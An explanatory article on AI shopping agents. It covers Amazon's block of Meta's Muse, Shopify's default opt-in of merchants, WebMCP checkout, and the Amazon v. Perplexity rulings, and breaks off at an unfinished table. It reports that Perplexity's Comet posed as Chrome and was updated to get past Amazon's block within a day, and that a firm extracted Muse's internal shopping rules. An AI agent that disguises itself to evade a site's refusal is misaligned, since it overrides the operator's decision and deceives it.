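Amazon asked Meta to keep Muse off its store, and Meta refused. Amazon then blocked the agent over concerns about security, privacy and transparency, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. The companies have since held talks about letting Muse in, but the block was still in place in late November.

### The request, the refusal and the block

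Amazon wanted Meta to remove its site from Muse entirely, which would have stopped the assistant from even comparing prices there. It probably asked more than once, since MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026) refers to "denied requests."

Bishop's article appeared at 11:05 p.m. Seattle time on September 20. It was already September 21 on the East Coast and in Europe, which is probably why some reports give the later date. Amazon may have started blocking Muse before the article came out. The news broke within a day of the Shopify announcement.

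When shoppers sent Muse to Amazon, the company told them in a pop-up window that continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violated its terms, "which our customers have agreed to", according to Kitson's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* (2026). Kitson's article credits the Dutch publication Emerce, so the quotation may be a translation and may differ slightly from the original wording. Amazon based its objection on its agreement with shoppers, who had accepted its terms by opening an account.

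Amazon had few other rules to cite. Its robots.txt file can exclude a program only by name, and Muse had no name of its own, as Manic (2026) explained in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*. The courts had not helped much either. Ten days before the block, a federal appeals court left in place a ruling that let Perplexity's AI agent shop on Amazon for users, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

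If Muse didn't identify itself, Amazon must have recognized it some other way, possibly by its network address. Muse's browser runs in Meta's cloud, not on the shopper's phone, so Amazon could detect at least some of Muse's visits without Meta's help. Meta could make this harder by changing how Muse connects.

### Amazon's case against Muse

Amazon said Muse had entered its store, captured customers' credentials and shopped without disclosing that it was an AI agent or which company ran it, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

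Amazon bases its complaint about disclosure on its terms of service. The terms require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of the website, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An agent can identify itself through its user-agent string, a line of text that a browser or other program sends when it requests a page.

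Meta could not have met those terms just by having Muse identify itself. An agent that stays on public pages can look up the price of a coffee grinder, but it can't use a customer's account to order one. Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves was therefore only part of its objection.

The complaint about credentials is partly a dispute over words. Meta says Muse can't see a user's passwords, while Amazon objects to another company holding them. Both can be true, although TechSpot thought Amazon's statement partly contradicted Meta's. If a shopper gives Muse an Amazon password, Meta's systems store it even if the AI model never reads it.

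An Amazon spokesman also told Forbes that outside shopping applications should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". Amazon had already used almost the same sentence about Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent. In that statement, Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps that take orders for restaurants and online travel agencies that book airline seats.

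The comparison is partly reasonable, because a travel agency that sells an airline's tickets normally has an agreement with the airline, and the two can settle who handles a cancellation. But Muse also resembles a personal assistant who shops with the customer's card, and people don't expect an assistant to have a contract with every shop. Amazon's principle is easiest to accept for an agent that acts as a sales channel, while Meta can say that Muse acts for the shopper.

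### What can go wrong with an order

Amazon has described the damage to service in more detail for Perplexity's Comet than for Muse. In its complaint against Perplexity, Amazon alleged that Comet bypassed Amazon's personalization and introduced errors in prices and delivery estimates, according to an article on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. Amazon also called the shopping and customer service experience in Comet "significantly degraded".

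Such errors are easy to make on a store like Amazon. Several sellers may offer the same coffee grinder at different prices, and the delivery date depends on the customer's address and membership. Suppose an agent reports a price of $60 and delivery on Thursday, but the $60 offer is from a slower seller. When the grinder arrives the following Monday, the customer will probably complain to Amazon. If the agent also chose the wrong model, Amazon has to process a return it didn't cause.

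In a letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) cited risks to the shopping experience, customer trust and data security as reasons Comet should identify itself. Identification would help with these problems because a store that knows which orders came from an agent can check whether they lead to more returns and ask the agent's developer to fix a recurring mistake.

None of this shows how often Muse gets an Amazon order wrong. Comet is a different product, and Muse may be better or worse. But Juozas Kaziukėnas found Muse's method of reading web pages slow and fragile, which makes Amazon's worry plausible.

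If Amazon wanted agents in its store, it could reduce such errors by giving them structured data, as Shopify does. Concern about quality therefore explains Amazon's objection to unapproved access better than it explains a refusal to offer any access.

### Meta's reply

Meta first responded by refusing to remove Amazon. It addressed the concern about passwords with the safeguards in its launch post. Mark Zuckerberg was more conciliatory in October. "Obviously, not everyone wants to be an early adopter," he said, adding that Meta would work with companies on terms that made sense for them (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'*).

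This suggests that reluctant stores are just slow to adopt a new technology and will eventually join. It doesn't address a store that has considered the matter and wants to stay out, as Amazon did when it asked Meta to take Muse off its store. Zuckerberg's offer to negotiate is also hard to reconcile with Meta's decision to keep Muse there after that request.

Meta had a practical reason to resist, because a shopping agent that can't search Amazon is much less useful to people who buy most things there. If Meta had removed Amazon on request, other large stores could have expected the same treatment, and Muse might have ended up with only the stores that had signed agreements.

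### Amazon's own agent in other people's stores

Critics accuse Amazon of doing to other retailers what it won't let Meta do to Amazon. Its Buy for Me agent has bought products from other retailers' websites for Amazon customers, and it included those retailers unless they opted out. A related program, Shop Direct, brings outside merchants' catalogs to Amazon and its Alexa assistant. Thompson (2026) wrote in *Amazon’s Shop Direct Strategy Could Reshape AI Shopping* that the program has raised questions about data rights and how much control merchants keep.

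Amazon's best defense is that retailers can opt out of its own shopping agent, Buy for Me. Amazon says an agent should respect a store's decision about whether to participate. Amazon declined to take part in Muse, but Meta continued anyway. On this reading, Amazon asked Meta only for the same choice it already gives other retailers.

But Amazon treats silence differently in the two cases. Its agent may buy from a small pottery shop that has never heard of Buy for Me, while Amazon's terms forbid other companies' agents from accessing customers' accounts without its permission. Amazon also has lawyers and engineers who can spot an unfamiliar agent within days, whereas the shop's owner may learn about Buy for Me only when a strange order comes in.

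Amazon could remove most of the inconsistency by asking retailers before it included them. Buy for Me would then cover fewer retailers, since many small shops would never reply. Meta faces the same problem with Muse, as would any company that promises an agent that can shop everywhere.

### Advertising and Alexa for Shopping

The other criticism is that Amazon is protecting its own business. Advertising brought in $68.6 billion, nearly 10% of Amazon's yearly revenue, according to Herrera's *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (2026). Much of that advertising money depends on people looking at the store's pages.

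When someone searches Amazon for a coffee grinder, brands pay to appear near the top of the results. Muse might read the same results, compare prices and reviews, and show the shopper three grinders in a chat. The shopper would never see the sponsored listings, so brands would have less reason to pay for them, and Amazon would lose the chance to suggest coffee beans. In *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, Goswami (2026) described Amazon as wanting to keep control of the human attention it can sell to advertisers and use to promote add-on purchases.

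Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, discussed outside shopping agents on an October 29 earnings call without naming Muse. Amazon's advertising revenue had grown 11% in the quarter, less than analysts expected. Jassy said outside agents had not caused the shortfall and predicted that growth would return to the high teens in the holiday quarter. He said few customers shopped through such agents because the experience was "still not great, nor more convenient than coming to a retailer directly".

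He was probably right that agents hadn't yet cost Amazon much. Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse, that over a quarter of users shopped with it, and that the average purchase was above $200. If 2.5 million people had each made one $200 purchase, the total would be $500 million. Losing all of those sales would have cost Amazon less than a tenth of 1% of its yearly revenue.

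This doesn't answer the criticism, though, because a company can block an agent to prevent future losses. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that agents could account for $190 billion to $385 billion of US online spending by 2030, or 10% to 20% of the market. People familiar with the talks between the two companies told Herrera that Amazon worries that agents could reduce its advertising revenue and weaken its relationship with customers.

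Amazon also has its own assistant, Alexa for Shopping, which more than 400 million customers used in the past year. Jassy expects to work with general-purpose agents eventually but believes Alexa will be the "primary shopping agent customers use to shop Amazon", according to Constantin's *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (2026). He argues that Alexa already has a customer's purchase history, address and payment details.

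Some of that advantage comes from Amazon's control of the store. Muse could read the same purchase history if the customer and Amazon both allowed it. Jassy also said that US customers who use Alexa for Shopping spend 50% more per order than those who don't. If the assistant causes that difference, Amazon would have a strong reason to steer people toward it. But the orders may be larger because people use an assistant for purchases like televisions and not for reordering soap.

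Amazon's security concerns could be sincere even though the block also protects its revenue. One way to tell the motives apart would be to see how Amazon treated an agent that identified itself and kept passwords from its developer but still skipped the ads. In November, Jassy told a conference held by the news outlet Semafor that outside agents might be allowed in if they provided a "fair exchange of value", which suggests that even a safe agent would have to offer Amazon something in return.

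### Other agents and other stores

Kitson reported that Amazon prohibits all outside AI agents, not just Muse, from visiting its store or making purchases there. TechSpot reported that Amazon was also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI, but gave no date and quoted no statement from Amazon about this. The article appeared on September 25, a few days before OpenAI launched Dots, its rival to Muse, so it probably referred to older OpenAI products.

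An earlier ban may have added to the confusion. According to Digiday's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more*, Amazon added six AI-related crawlers to its robots.txt file in August 2025, and the file then barred bots from Meta, Google, Huawei, Mistral and others. Crawlers collect pages in bulk, for example to train AI models, while a shopping agent visits a store for one customer. The 2025 ban shows that Amazon already distrusted these companies' bots, but it isn't evidence of a separate block on Google's or OpenAI's shopping agents.

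By late October, Walmart and Best Buy had joined Shopify among the partners that accept Muse, according to Herrera. Walmart's choice is more surprising because it also has a website advertising business to protect, but it may hope to win customers from Amazon. The reports don't establish how much Muse can do at either store, such as whether it can pay without sending the shopper to the retailer's website.

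Target and Etsy support the UCP standard, which suggests they are open to some form of AI shopping, but a company can adopt the standard and still choose which agents to admit.

### The talks between Amazon and Meta

Amazon has sued Perplexity but does not appear to have sued Meta. Instead, Amazon and Meta have met several times to discuss connecting Muse to Amazon's store, Herrera reported on November 25. Both companies declined to comment. People familiar with the talks said it was unclear whether or how soon the companies would agree, and that both chief executives would probably have to approve any deal. The companies do not appear to have reached an agreement by early December, so Muse had no access to Amazon on Black Friday.

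Jassy had already said on November 17 that Amazon was talking to "all these companies" and needed to find a good customer experience, according to the Chinese financial news service 新浪财经 (2026). He didn't name the companies, so Amazon may also be negotiating with other developers of agents.

Search results and advertising are the main issues in the talks with Meta, and they are hard to separate because Amazon's search results include sponsored products. If Muse kept Amazon's order, Amazon could continue selling the top places, but Muse would be showing ads in an app that Meta launched without any. If Muse ranked the products itself, shoppers might get better suggestions, but Amazon would lose some of the advertising it sells to brands. Meta could compensate Amazon by paying a fee or a share of each sale, which might count as Jassy's "fair exchange of value".

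Amazon's original complaints may be easier to settle. An approved connection could identify Muse to Amazon with every request, and customers could authorize Muse through Amazon without giving Meta their passwords. Amazon could also supply current prices and delivery dates directly.

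## Merchants enrolled by default

On September 8, Shopify began sharing eligible stores' products with Meta through Shopify Catalog unless the merchant had already changed a setting to opt out. As a result, many merchants were connected to Muse before they had heard of it. Amazon, by contrast, objected to Muse and blocked it.

For example, a two-person tea shop that ships across the United States probably had its teas in the Catalog already. Once Meta became a channel, Muse could find them there and suggest a tin of sencha to someone who asked for green tea, without the owners having filled in a form or installed anything.

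Shopify was applying an existing policy to one more company. It had announced on March 24, 2026 that eligible stores would be included in its AI channels by default, according to Pasilobus' *Your Shopify Store Is Now Inside ChatGPT* (2026), a guide for merchants.

### The settings

Merchants find the controls in their Shopify admin under "Sales channels", then "Agentic". The main setting, "Allow Shopify to manage for me", is on by default. Bily's *Shopify AI channels* explains that it connects the store to every available channel, turns on direct checkout where the channel supports it, and enrols the store in future channels. Meta was added through this automatic enrolment.

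A merchant who turns the main setting off can manage each channel separately. Catalog access determines whether a channel may use the store's product data, and direct checkout determines where the shopper pays. For the tea shop and Meta, the combinations work like this:

| Setting | What the shopper gets | What the merchant gets |
|---|---|---|
| Shopify manages (the default) | Finds the tea in Muse and can buy it there | Orders attributed to Meta, and automatic enrolment in future channels |
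| Manual, Catalog access on, direct checkout on | Finds the tea in Muse and can buy it there | Orders attributed to Meta, and a choice about each future channel |
| Manual, Catalog access on, direct checkout off | Finds the tea in Muse but pays on the shop's website | A visit to the store, with its usual checkout and tracking |
| Manual, Catalog access off | Doesn't see the tea through the Catalog, though Muse may find it on the web | No Catalog listing in Muse, but the products stay in the Catalog |

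The option in the third row may suit a merchant who wants to reach Muse's users but also wants them to see the store. It requires two changes because the merchant first has to stop Shopify from managing the channels.

### How far a merchant can leave

A merchant can cut Meta off from the Catalog at any time, but Shopify may take up to seven days to stop sharing the data, according to Bily. The products stay in the Catalog, where Shopify can use them for search on the merchant's own site and in Shop, its shopping app. According to Shopify's Help Center, "You can't opt out of Shopify Catalog itself."

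Meta may have other ways to get the same information. Muse can still open the tea shop's website in its browser, since the Catalog setting doesn't stop software from reading public pages. Bily also lists Meta among the companies that can get products from an existing Shopify sales channel instead. Merchants who run shoppable ads on Instagram need such a channel, "Facebook and Instagram by Meta", and have to sync their products to it. A tea shop that advertises there would need to check both connections to know whether Meta still receives its product data.

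Merchants can also withhold a single product. Pasilobus advises setting its status to "Unlisted", which keeps it out of AI channels but also removes it from search engines, so the tea shop couldn't hide a rare oolong from Muse this way without also hiding it from Google.

Under Shopify's supplemental terms for Agentic Storefronts, merchants license their product descriptions, photos and other material to Shopify, which can sublicense them to the companies that run the channels. The license and any sublicenses survive even if the merchant leaves Shopify. A merchant who switches Meta off therefore stops sending it new data, but may not end Meta's right to use what it has already received.

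### What direct checkout leaves out

The product exclusions affected the tea shop more than the limit to US customers, which made little difference. It could sell a plain tin of sencha through direct checkout, but not a monthly subscription, a gift bundle of three teas, a tin engraved with the buyer's name, or the cases it sells only to cafés.

In *Variant Bundles or Combined Listing Inclusion in Agentic Commerce?*, a post on Shopify's developer forum, the merchant ChrisBradley complained that their store relied on bundles and so couldn't use the Meta feature. A Shopify employee replied that other merchants had raised the same problem, but couldn't confirm when or whether Shopify would support bundles. For stores like this one, default enrolment mostly helps shoppers discover products.

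### What the merchant can no longer measure

Online stores usually track shoppers with pixels, small pieces of code that run in the shopper's browser and record actions such as viewing a product or starting a checkout. Google Analytics, a measurement service, also runs code there. Purva reports that neither Google Analytics nor a merchant's custom pixels run in Meta's direct checkout.

Shopify instead sends one server-to-server event when the checkout starts and another when it finishes. These messages go from Shopify's computers to another company's without passing through the shopper's browser.

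These events record the sale but little of what led to it. If a shopper compares four teas in Muse and buys one, the shop learns which tea sold, but its usual tools don't record the other three or the question that led the shopper there.

Merchants can also misread their conversion rate. Suppose Shopify attributes 20 orders to Meta in a month, ten from direct checkout and ten from shoppers whom Muse sent to the website. If the website received 100 visits from Muse, an owner who divides 20 by 100 will conclude that a fifth of the visits led to an order. The true figure is a tenth, because the direct checkout orders involved no visit. Shopify's channel reports list sales, orders, visits and the website's conversion rate separately, but Bily found that the reports weren't yet available for "headless" stores, which use Shopify behind a website built with other software.

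Email marketing depends on tracking too. Many stores send a reminder to shoppers who leave without paying and ask buyers at checkout to join a mailing list. Shopify warns in its terms that both features may work differently in an AI channel, as may custom delivery options and payment methods. Under the terms, merchants who need any of these are responsible for deciding whether to switch the channel off.

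### The objection about consent

Critics object first to the timing. Shopify announced the Meta channel on the day it began sharing the data, so even merchants who read the announcement immediately could only opt out after sharing had begun. *Shopify mete tu catálogo en Muse de Meta sin pedir permiso* (2026), a Spanish commentary from TIC's en la Web, argued that most merchants don't open advanced settings until something goes wrong. It gave no figures, but the claim is plausible for shops whose owners also pack the orders. The commentary also mocked the promise that merchants needed no further setup, because Shopify had already set them up, and said this mainly saved Meta effort.

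Neely (2026), in *Agentic commerce defaults*, asked merchants whether they knew which AI channels carried their products, and whether that was their decision "or a setting you never touched". Neely, who advises companies on technology and AI governance, saw the same practice at Amazon, whose Buy for Me agent also includes other retailers unless they opt out. Manic emphasised future channels, writing in his headline that Shopify now enrols stores "in every new AI shopping channel". On that view, even a merchant who is content with Muse has let Shopify choose which company comes next.

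Shopify's terms support this objection more strongly than the critics' examples do. Under those terms, merchants who continue to take part after Shopify adds a channel thereby accept the channel's own terms, which for Meta are an addendum to the Meta Seller Agreement. Shopify isn't a party to that contract and accepts no liability for the channel. If the tea shop's owners did nothing on September 8, they may have entered a contract with Meta without reading it.

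Shopify's terms dated July 7, two months before Muse launched, already listed Meta's addendum, so Shopify could argue that it gave merchants notice. But a merchant who read the terms then could not have known that the addendum would cover a personal agent, because Meta had not announced one and Shopify was also preparing a checkout for Meta's ads.

Shopify has also changed its data-sharing terms for merchants more than once. Shugert (2026) wrote that Shopify notified millions of merchants in May before it widened the ways AI partners could use Catalog data. On October 27, Southern (2026) reported in *Shopify Moves AI Agent Knowledge Base Into Merchant Admin* that Shopify now also publishes stores' policies and contact details to AI agents unless the merchant changes this default. Most stores already show both on their websites, so the loss of privacy is probably small. Still, an owner who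 reviewed the settings in September would have had to review them again in October.

### The objection about customers and control

On its Agentic Storefronts page, Shopify tells merchants that they own the customer relationship and decide where to share their product data. This is largely right for the order itself, since the merchant makes the sale and has the record of it.

Merchants have a harder time keeping their relationship with the customer. A shopper who buys sencha in Muse may associate the purchase with Muse, and next time may ask for "more green tea" without naming the shop. TIC's en la Web made a similar argument, and added that the merchant still has to answer the customer's email if the shopper was promised something in Muse that wasn't in the listing.

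Meta also receives information about the sale. Shopify's terms allow it to give a channel the customer's personal data to process the order, report on delivery, prevent fraud and comply with the law. They also allow any other use the merchant has authorized, which the merchant may have done by accepting Meta's terms. Meta's own policies cover the data it collects directly from the shopper, and the tea shop has no say in those policies.

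The other complaint is about control over what shoppers see. TIC's en la Web pointed out that a merchant can't tell how often Muse considered its product but recommended a competitor's. According to Bily, Shopify does show merchants searches in which their products appeared and lets them preview how the Catalog would rank those products. But Muse can reorder the results, so the preview doesn't show what Muse users see.

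A look at Muse's own instructions suggests why this matters. Profound, which sells software for tracking how AI agents treat brands, said it extracted a shopping file from Muse on September 25. Neely's *Meta Muse shortlist rules compress discovery* (2026) summarizes the reported rules:

- Muse should check no more than three stores on the open web for each request.
- Its top five products must come from well-known merchants.
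- It should discard listings priced far below what is normal for the category.

These rules would hurt the tea shop, which is little known and might cut its prices to attract its first customers. They also weaken Shopify's claim that agents help smaller brands. However, the limit of three stores would make it more valuable to be in a catalog that Muse can search, because a small shop is unlikely to be one of the three. Neely urged caution about the details because Profound's sample was small and Meta may have changed the file. It is also unclear how the rules apply to products from Shopify's Catalog.

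### Shopify's defense of the default

Shopify advertises default enrollment as a service, though critics describe it as a problem. In *Your products optimized for AI*, the company promises that it "gets your products in AI channels automatically", and in *How agentic commerce works* it extends this to "every current and future AI partner". The tea shop could therefore appear in Muse on launch day, which few two-person shops would have managed if they had to build the connection themselves.

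If Shopify had asked first, many owners would never have answered, including some who would have welcomed the sales. Most of the shops that missed out would have been small, because large retailers have staff who follow such announcements. A merchant who dislikes the default can turn it off.

This is a good argument for sharing product listings. The tea shop already publishes its prices and photos, and search engines copy them without asking. An assistant that shows the same information and sends the shopper to the website takes little from the shop.

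The argument is weaker for direct checkout, where the default can commit the merchant to another company's terms, change what the shop can measure and remove parts of its checkout. Shopify already has separate controls for listings and checkout, so it could share listings by default and ask merchants before turning on payment. A shop that ignored the question would still appear in Muse, and its customers would pay on its website. The shop would lose some sales from shoppers who gave up when they had to leave the assistant.

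Being able to leave also protects only merchants who know they are enrolled. Shopify could support its position by publishing how many merchants have opened the settings and kept Meta on. The share who have never switched it off would be less informative, since it would include everyone who hadn't heard of the channel.

### Google's checkout became automatic too

Within days of Amazon's block, Google made a similar change. It told Shopify merchants that their products were "now eligible for native checkout" in AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search, and in its Gemini assistant. Eligible products were included automatically. Neely notes that merchants had to apply for the same checkout earlier in the year.

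Unlike Muse, Google's products were not new to these merchants. The Paypers had listed AI Mode and Gemini among the original Agentic Storefronts channels in the spring, and many stores had sent their listings to Google for years. Merchants had connected their stores to Google so that shoppers would click through to them, but from September some shoppers might buy the product without leaving Google. To keep the sale on their own site, merchants had to switch off the new checkout by hand.

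The effect on email marketing is clearer for Google's checkout than for Meta's. Aimerce's *Google just built a checkout layer on top of your store* describes what happens at a store that uses Klaviyo, a marketing service. When someone buys through Google's checkout, the order reaches Klaviyo through Shopify's servers, so the shop can still send a thank-you message and track the customer's spending. But the signal that a shopper has started a checkout normally comes from the store's website, which never loads. If the shopper gives up halfway, Klaviyo gets no signal and the shop can't send its usual reminder. Aimerce sells tools for this kind of tracking, but its explanation fits the way browser code works.

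### WebMCP at the checkout

On September 28, a week after the Muse partnership, Shopify released tools that let an agent in the shopper's own browser complete a purchase on the merchant's website. The tools were on by default, and this time there was no documented way for merchants to opt out.

The tools use WebMCP, a proposed web standard that engineers at Google and Microsoft drafted. It lets a page give the browser a list of actions that an agent can call directly, such as "search the catalog" or "update the cart", so the agent doesn't have to study the page to work out which button adds an item to the cart. Shopify had already supplied the tools for searching the catalog and filling a cart. Shopify's *WebMCP support for Liquid and Hydrogen storefronts* describes them as live on every store built with Liquid, the template language behind its standard themes, with nothing to install or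 configure.

The September release added the last part of the purchase. McSaveney (2026), in *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on*, describes what an agent can now do. For a shopper who wants to send their sister a tin of tea, it would work as follows:

1. The shopper opens the tea shop's website in Chrome, and the agent finds the tin and puts it in the cart.
2. At checkout, the agent enters the sister's address, picks a shipping option and applies a discount code.
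3. The agent shows the shopper the order and the total, and asks for permission to buy.
4. The agent places the order with a card that the shopper has already saved in Shop Pay. If the bank wants a security check, the shopper completes it.

The agent can't change the contents of the order during checkout or enter a new card. Shoppers without Shop Pay have to choose the payment method themselves. Shopify instructs developers to get the buyer's permission, but McSaveney doesn't describe how Shopify would detect an agent that skipped this step.

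Shopify says the tools make agents faster and more reliable. In its tests, an agent that used them completed all 60 checkouts in about ten seconds each. An agent that clicked through the pages like a person took nearly three times as long and failed four times. Shopify ran the tests on its own demonstration shops, which may be simpler than a real store with pop-ups and extra apps, so the gap could differ in practice.

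WebMCP raises fewer of the concerns about customers than Meta's direct checkout. The purchase happens on the merchant's own website, in a tab the shopper can see, and Shopify's cart tools trigger the same actions that the store's theme and apps already use. The tea shop therefore keeps its branding and can still show a matching teapot, although an agent may ignore it. Shopify can also argue that it gave agents no new access, because they could already click the same buttons.

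The checkout tools raise a greater concern about consent, however. Meta's channel has an on/off switch, but McSaveney found none in the documentation for the checkout tools as of October 16. The rollout was also broader, reaching stores in New Zealand, where few shoppers yet had an agent that could use the tools. WebMCP was still being tested in Chrome and related browsers. Muse's browser runs in Meta's cloud, so the tools would help Muse only if that browser supports WebMCP.

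Merchants have one indirect way to slow an agent down. If an app in the checkout requires the buyer to do something, such as confirm a delivery date, Shopify hands that step to the person. The tools also don't appear in business-to-business checkouts. Pop-ups earlier in the visit are less dependable, since McSaveney warns that an agent may get stuck on them or ignore them. The tea shop might lose a newsletter subscriber that way, but a wine shop that relies on a pop-up to ask the buyer's age would have more reason to want a switch.

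## Whether a shopper's permission lets an agent into a store

When Muse opens Amazon's website for a customer, the visit could be seen as the customer shopping with a new kind of tool, much like a browser that fills in their address, or as Meta sending its own agent, which Amazon may turn away even though the customer invited it. The question rarely comes up at Shopify stores because Shopify has agreed to let Muse in. At Amazon, the answer determines whether the law supports the block or Amazon must rely on its technology alone.

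No court has ruled on Muse. The closest case is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose agent also shopped on Amazon with customers' permission.

### How the Perplexity dispute began

Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) traced the dispute in *Demand to Cease and Desist* to November 2024, when Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" feature placed customers' Amazon orders through a few accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon objected, partly because customers would have to return items through an account that wasn't theirs. Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies settled on terms.

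In 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. If a shopper asks the Assistant to buy printer ink on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The browser, running on the shopper's own computer, then requests the next page from Amazon.

Comet identified itself to Amazon as Google Chrome. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that, according to Amazon's complaint, a Perplexity executive denied that Comet was "agentic". Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got past it. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly changed how the Assistant identified itself after the barrier went up.

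### The lawsuit and the first ruling

Amazon sued in a federal court in California in November 2025. Its main claim was under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, or CFAA, a federal law against hacking that dates from 1984. To win, Amazon had to show that:

1. Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer.
2. It did so without authorization, or went beyond what it was authorized to do.
3. It obtained information as a result.
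4. The computer was a "protected" one, which covers almost any computer on the internet.
5. Someone lost at least $5,000 within a year.

Amazon also sued under California's computer crime law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which applies to anyone who knowingly accesses a computer without permission or causes someone else to do so.

Amazon asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop Perplexity while the case continued. Judge Maxine Chesney granted it on March 9, 2026, after indicating that the decision was close. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". She also found that Amazon had lost far more than $5,000, including the cost of the hours its employees had spent building tools to block Comet.

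Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power Ventures ran a website that combined people's contacts from several social networks, and it sent messages through Facebook with its users' consent. It continued after Facebook told it to stop. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that this violated the CFAA because the users' consent was not enough once Facebook had refused.

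### The Ninth Circuit's decision

Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction while it considered the case. On August 4, three judges canceled the injunction and returned the case to Chesney. Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote the opinion for all three in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*.

The judges decided the appeal on the first requirement, access. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which they read as a person or a company. The Assistant is a tool, so it can't break this law by itself, however advanced it is. The judges concluded that Perplexity hadn't used the tool to enter Amazon's computers, because Perplexity's servers only received screenshots and sent instructions. The shopper's browser exchanged the data with Amazon, so the shopper had entered Amazon's computers.

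*Power Ventures* didn't change their minds. The court in that case had assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers and focused on whether the access was authorized, so it never examined access itself, which was now the issue.

Smith's second reason was that the CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and courts resolve real ambiguity in such a law against liability under the "rule of lenity". If Perplexity were hacking Amazon, a customer who asked Comet to buy ink might be guilty of helping. The judges thought Congress was unlikely to have intended that.

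The California claim failed for the same reason, but the few sentences on it may be the weakest part of the opinion. California's law also covers a person who *causes* access, and a company arguably does so when its servers send the agent instructions for each page. The judges accepted that California might define access more broadly than the CFAA but still attributed the access to the shopper.

The judges were also unimpressed by Amazon's evidence of harm. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but the judges found the resulting damage to Amazon's reputation too abstract.

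The decision is narrow. It concerns a preliminary injunction, so the judges held only that Amazon was unlikely to win these claims. They declined to decide whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways, or whether a company with more control over its agent might count as entering the store. The judges added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The opinion does not require Amazon to admit any agent, so Amazon can continue to block Comet if it can detect the agent.

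Amazon asked a larger panel of the court to rehear the case (en banc review). It argued that the ruling should not "occupy the field" when there was so little case law, according to Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026). On September 10 the court rejected Amazon's latest bid to stop Perplexity, which was presumably this petition.

On September 21, as news of the Muse block spread, Amazon changed its approach and filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). It also accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a great deal because the ruling depends on how Comet exchanges data with Amazon. If Perplexity's servers turned out to contact Amazon's directly, Perplexity would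 lose the main basis for its victory. The district court does not appear to have ruled on the new complaint yet.

### How the ruling would apply to Muse

Muse is also software, so a court following this decision would ask whether Meta uses it to enter Amazon's computers. Any answer is a prediction, but lawyers have commented on some of the differences that would matter.

Someone who asks Muse for printer ink gives the same kind of instruction as a Comet user. But Muse also works after its user has closed the app. If it checked Amazon for a lower price every morning for a month, each visit would be harder to describe as the shopper's own. The law firm Shumaker expects that a case could come out differently if an agent acts without a specific instruction.

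The biggest difference is that Comet's browser runs on the shopper's computer, while Muse's runs in Meta's cloud. A Meta computer therefore contacts Amazon directly, which Perplexity's servers did not do on the facts before the court. Shumaker names this as another feature that could change the result. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) likewise described the ruling as covering agents that run on a shopper's own machine.

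Each user has a separate virtual machine, so Meta can reasonably reply that someone who rents a computer in the cloud and shops with it is still the one shopping. JOLT Digest, a Harvard publication on law and technology, describes a choice between two "framings". Under one, the company that provides the agent is an extension of the user, like a browser. Under the other, it is like a friend whom the user sends to the store, who needs the store's permission as well as the user's.

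However, Meta doesn't just rent out a computer; it also supplies the AI model that decides what to click, the program that approves or blocks Muse's actions and the storage that holds the shopper's passwords. Shumaker also lists control over credentials as a fact that could matter. Amazon would probably have a stronger hacking claim against Meta than it had against Perplexity. But Perplexity's servers also directed the clicks, and the judges didn't count that as access.

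If a court found that Meta had accessed Amazon's computers, it would next consider authorization, which the Ninth Circuit didn't reach in August. *Power Ventures* would help Amazon on that question. After Amazon's request and the block, Meta could hardly claim to believe that Muse had Amazon's permission. Disguising Muse to get around the block would weaken Meta's position further, since the *Power Ventures* court wrote that "technological gamesmanship" is no excuse once a company has withdrawn permission.

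The judges in Comet's case worried that shoppers could face criminal liability. That concern would help Meta, because a ruling that Meta was hacking could expose Muse's users to the same liability, wherever the browser runs.

Contract law raises fewer technical questions, because the Conditions of Use that Amazon cited in its pop-up forbid unauthorized agents whether they run on a phone or in a data center. But those conditions are an agreement between Amazon and its customers. Amazon could enforce them by closing customers' accounts, which would be unpopular and cost it sales. To win against Meta, it would probably have to show that Meta had accepted the conditions itself or had wrongfully led customers to break them.

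### How an agent can identify itself

A store that welcomes shopping agents still has to tell them apart from other visitors. A program that opens 40 pages about printer ink may be comparing prices for a customer, copying them for a competitor or preparing to test stolen cards. PPC Land reported that automated programs accounted for 53% of web requests by July 2026.

A store needs to know who runs the agent and which customer sent it. Most methods answer only one of these questions:

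| Method | What the store learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
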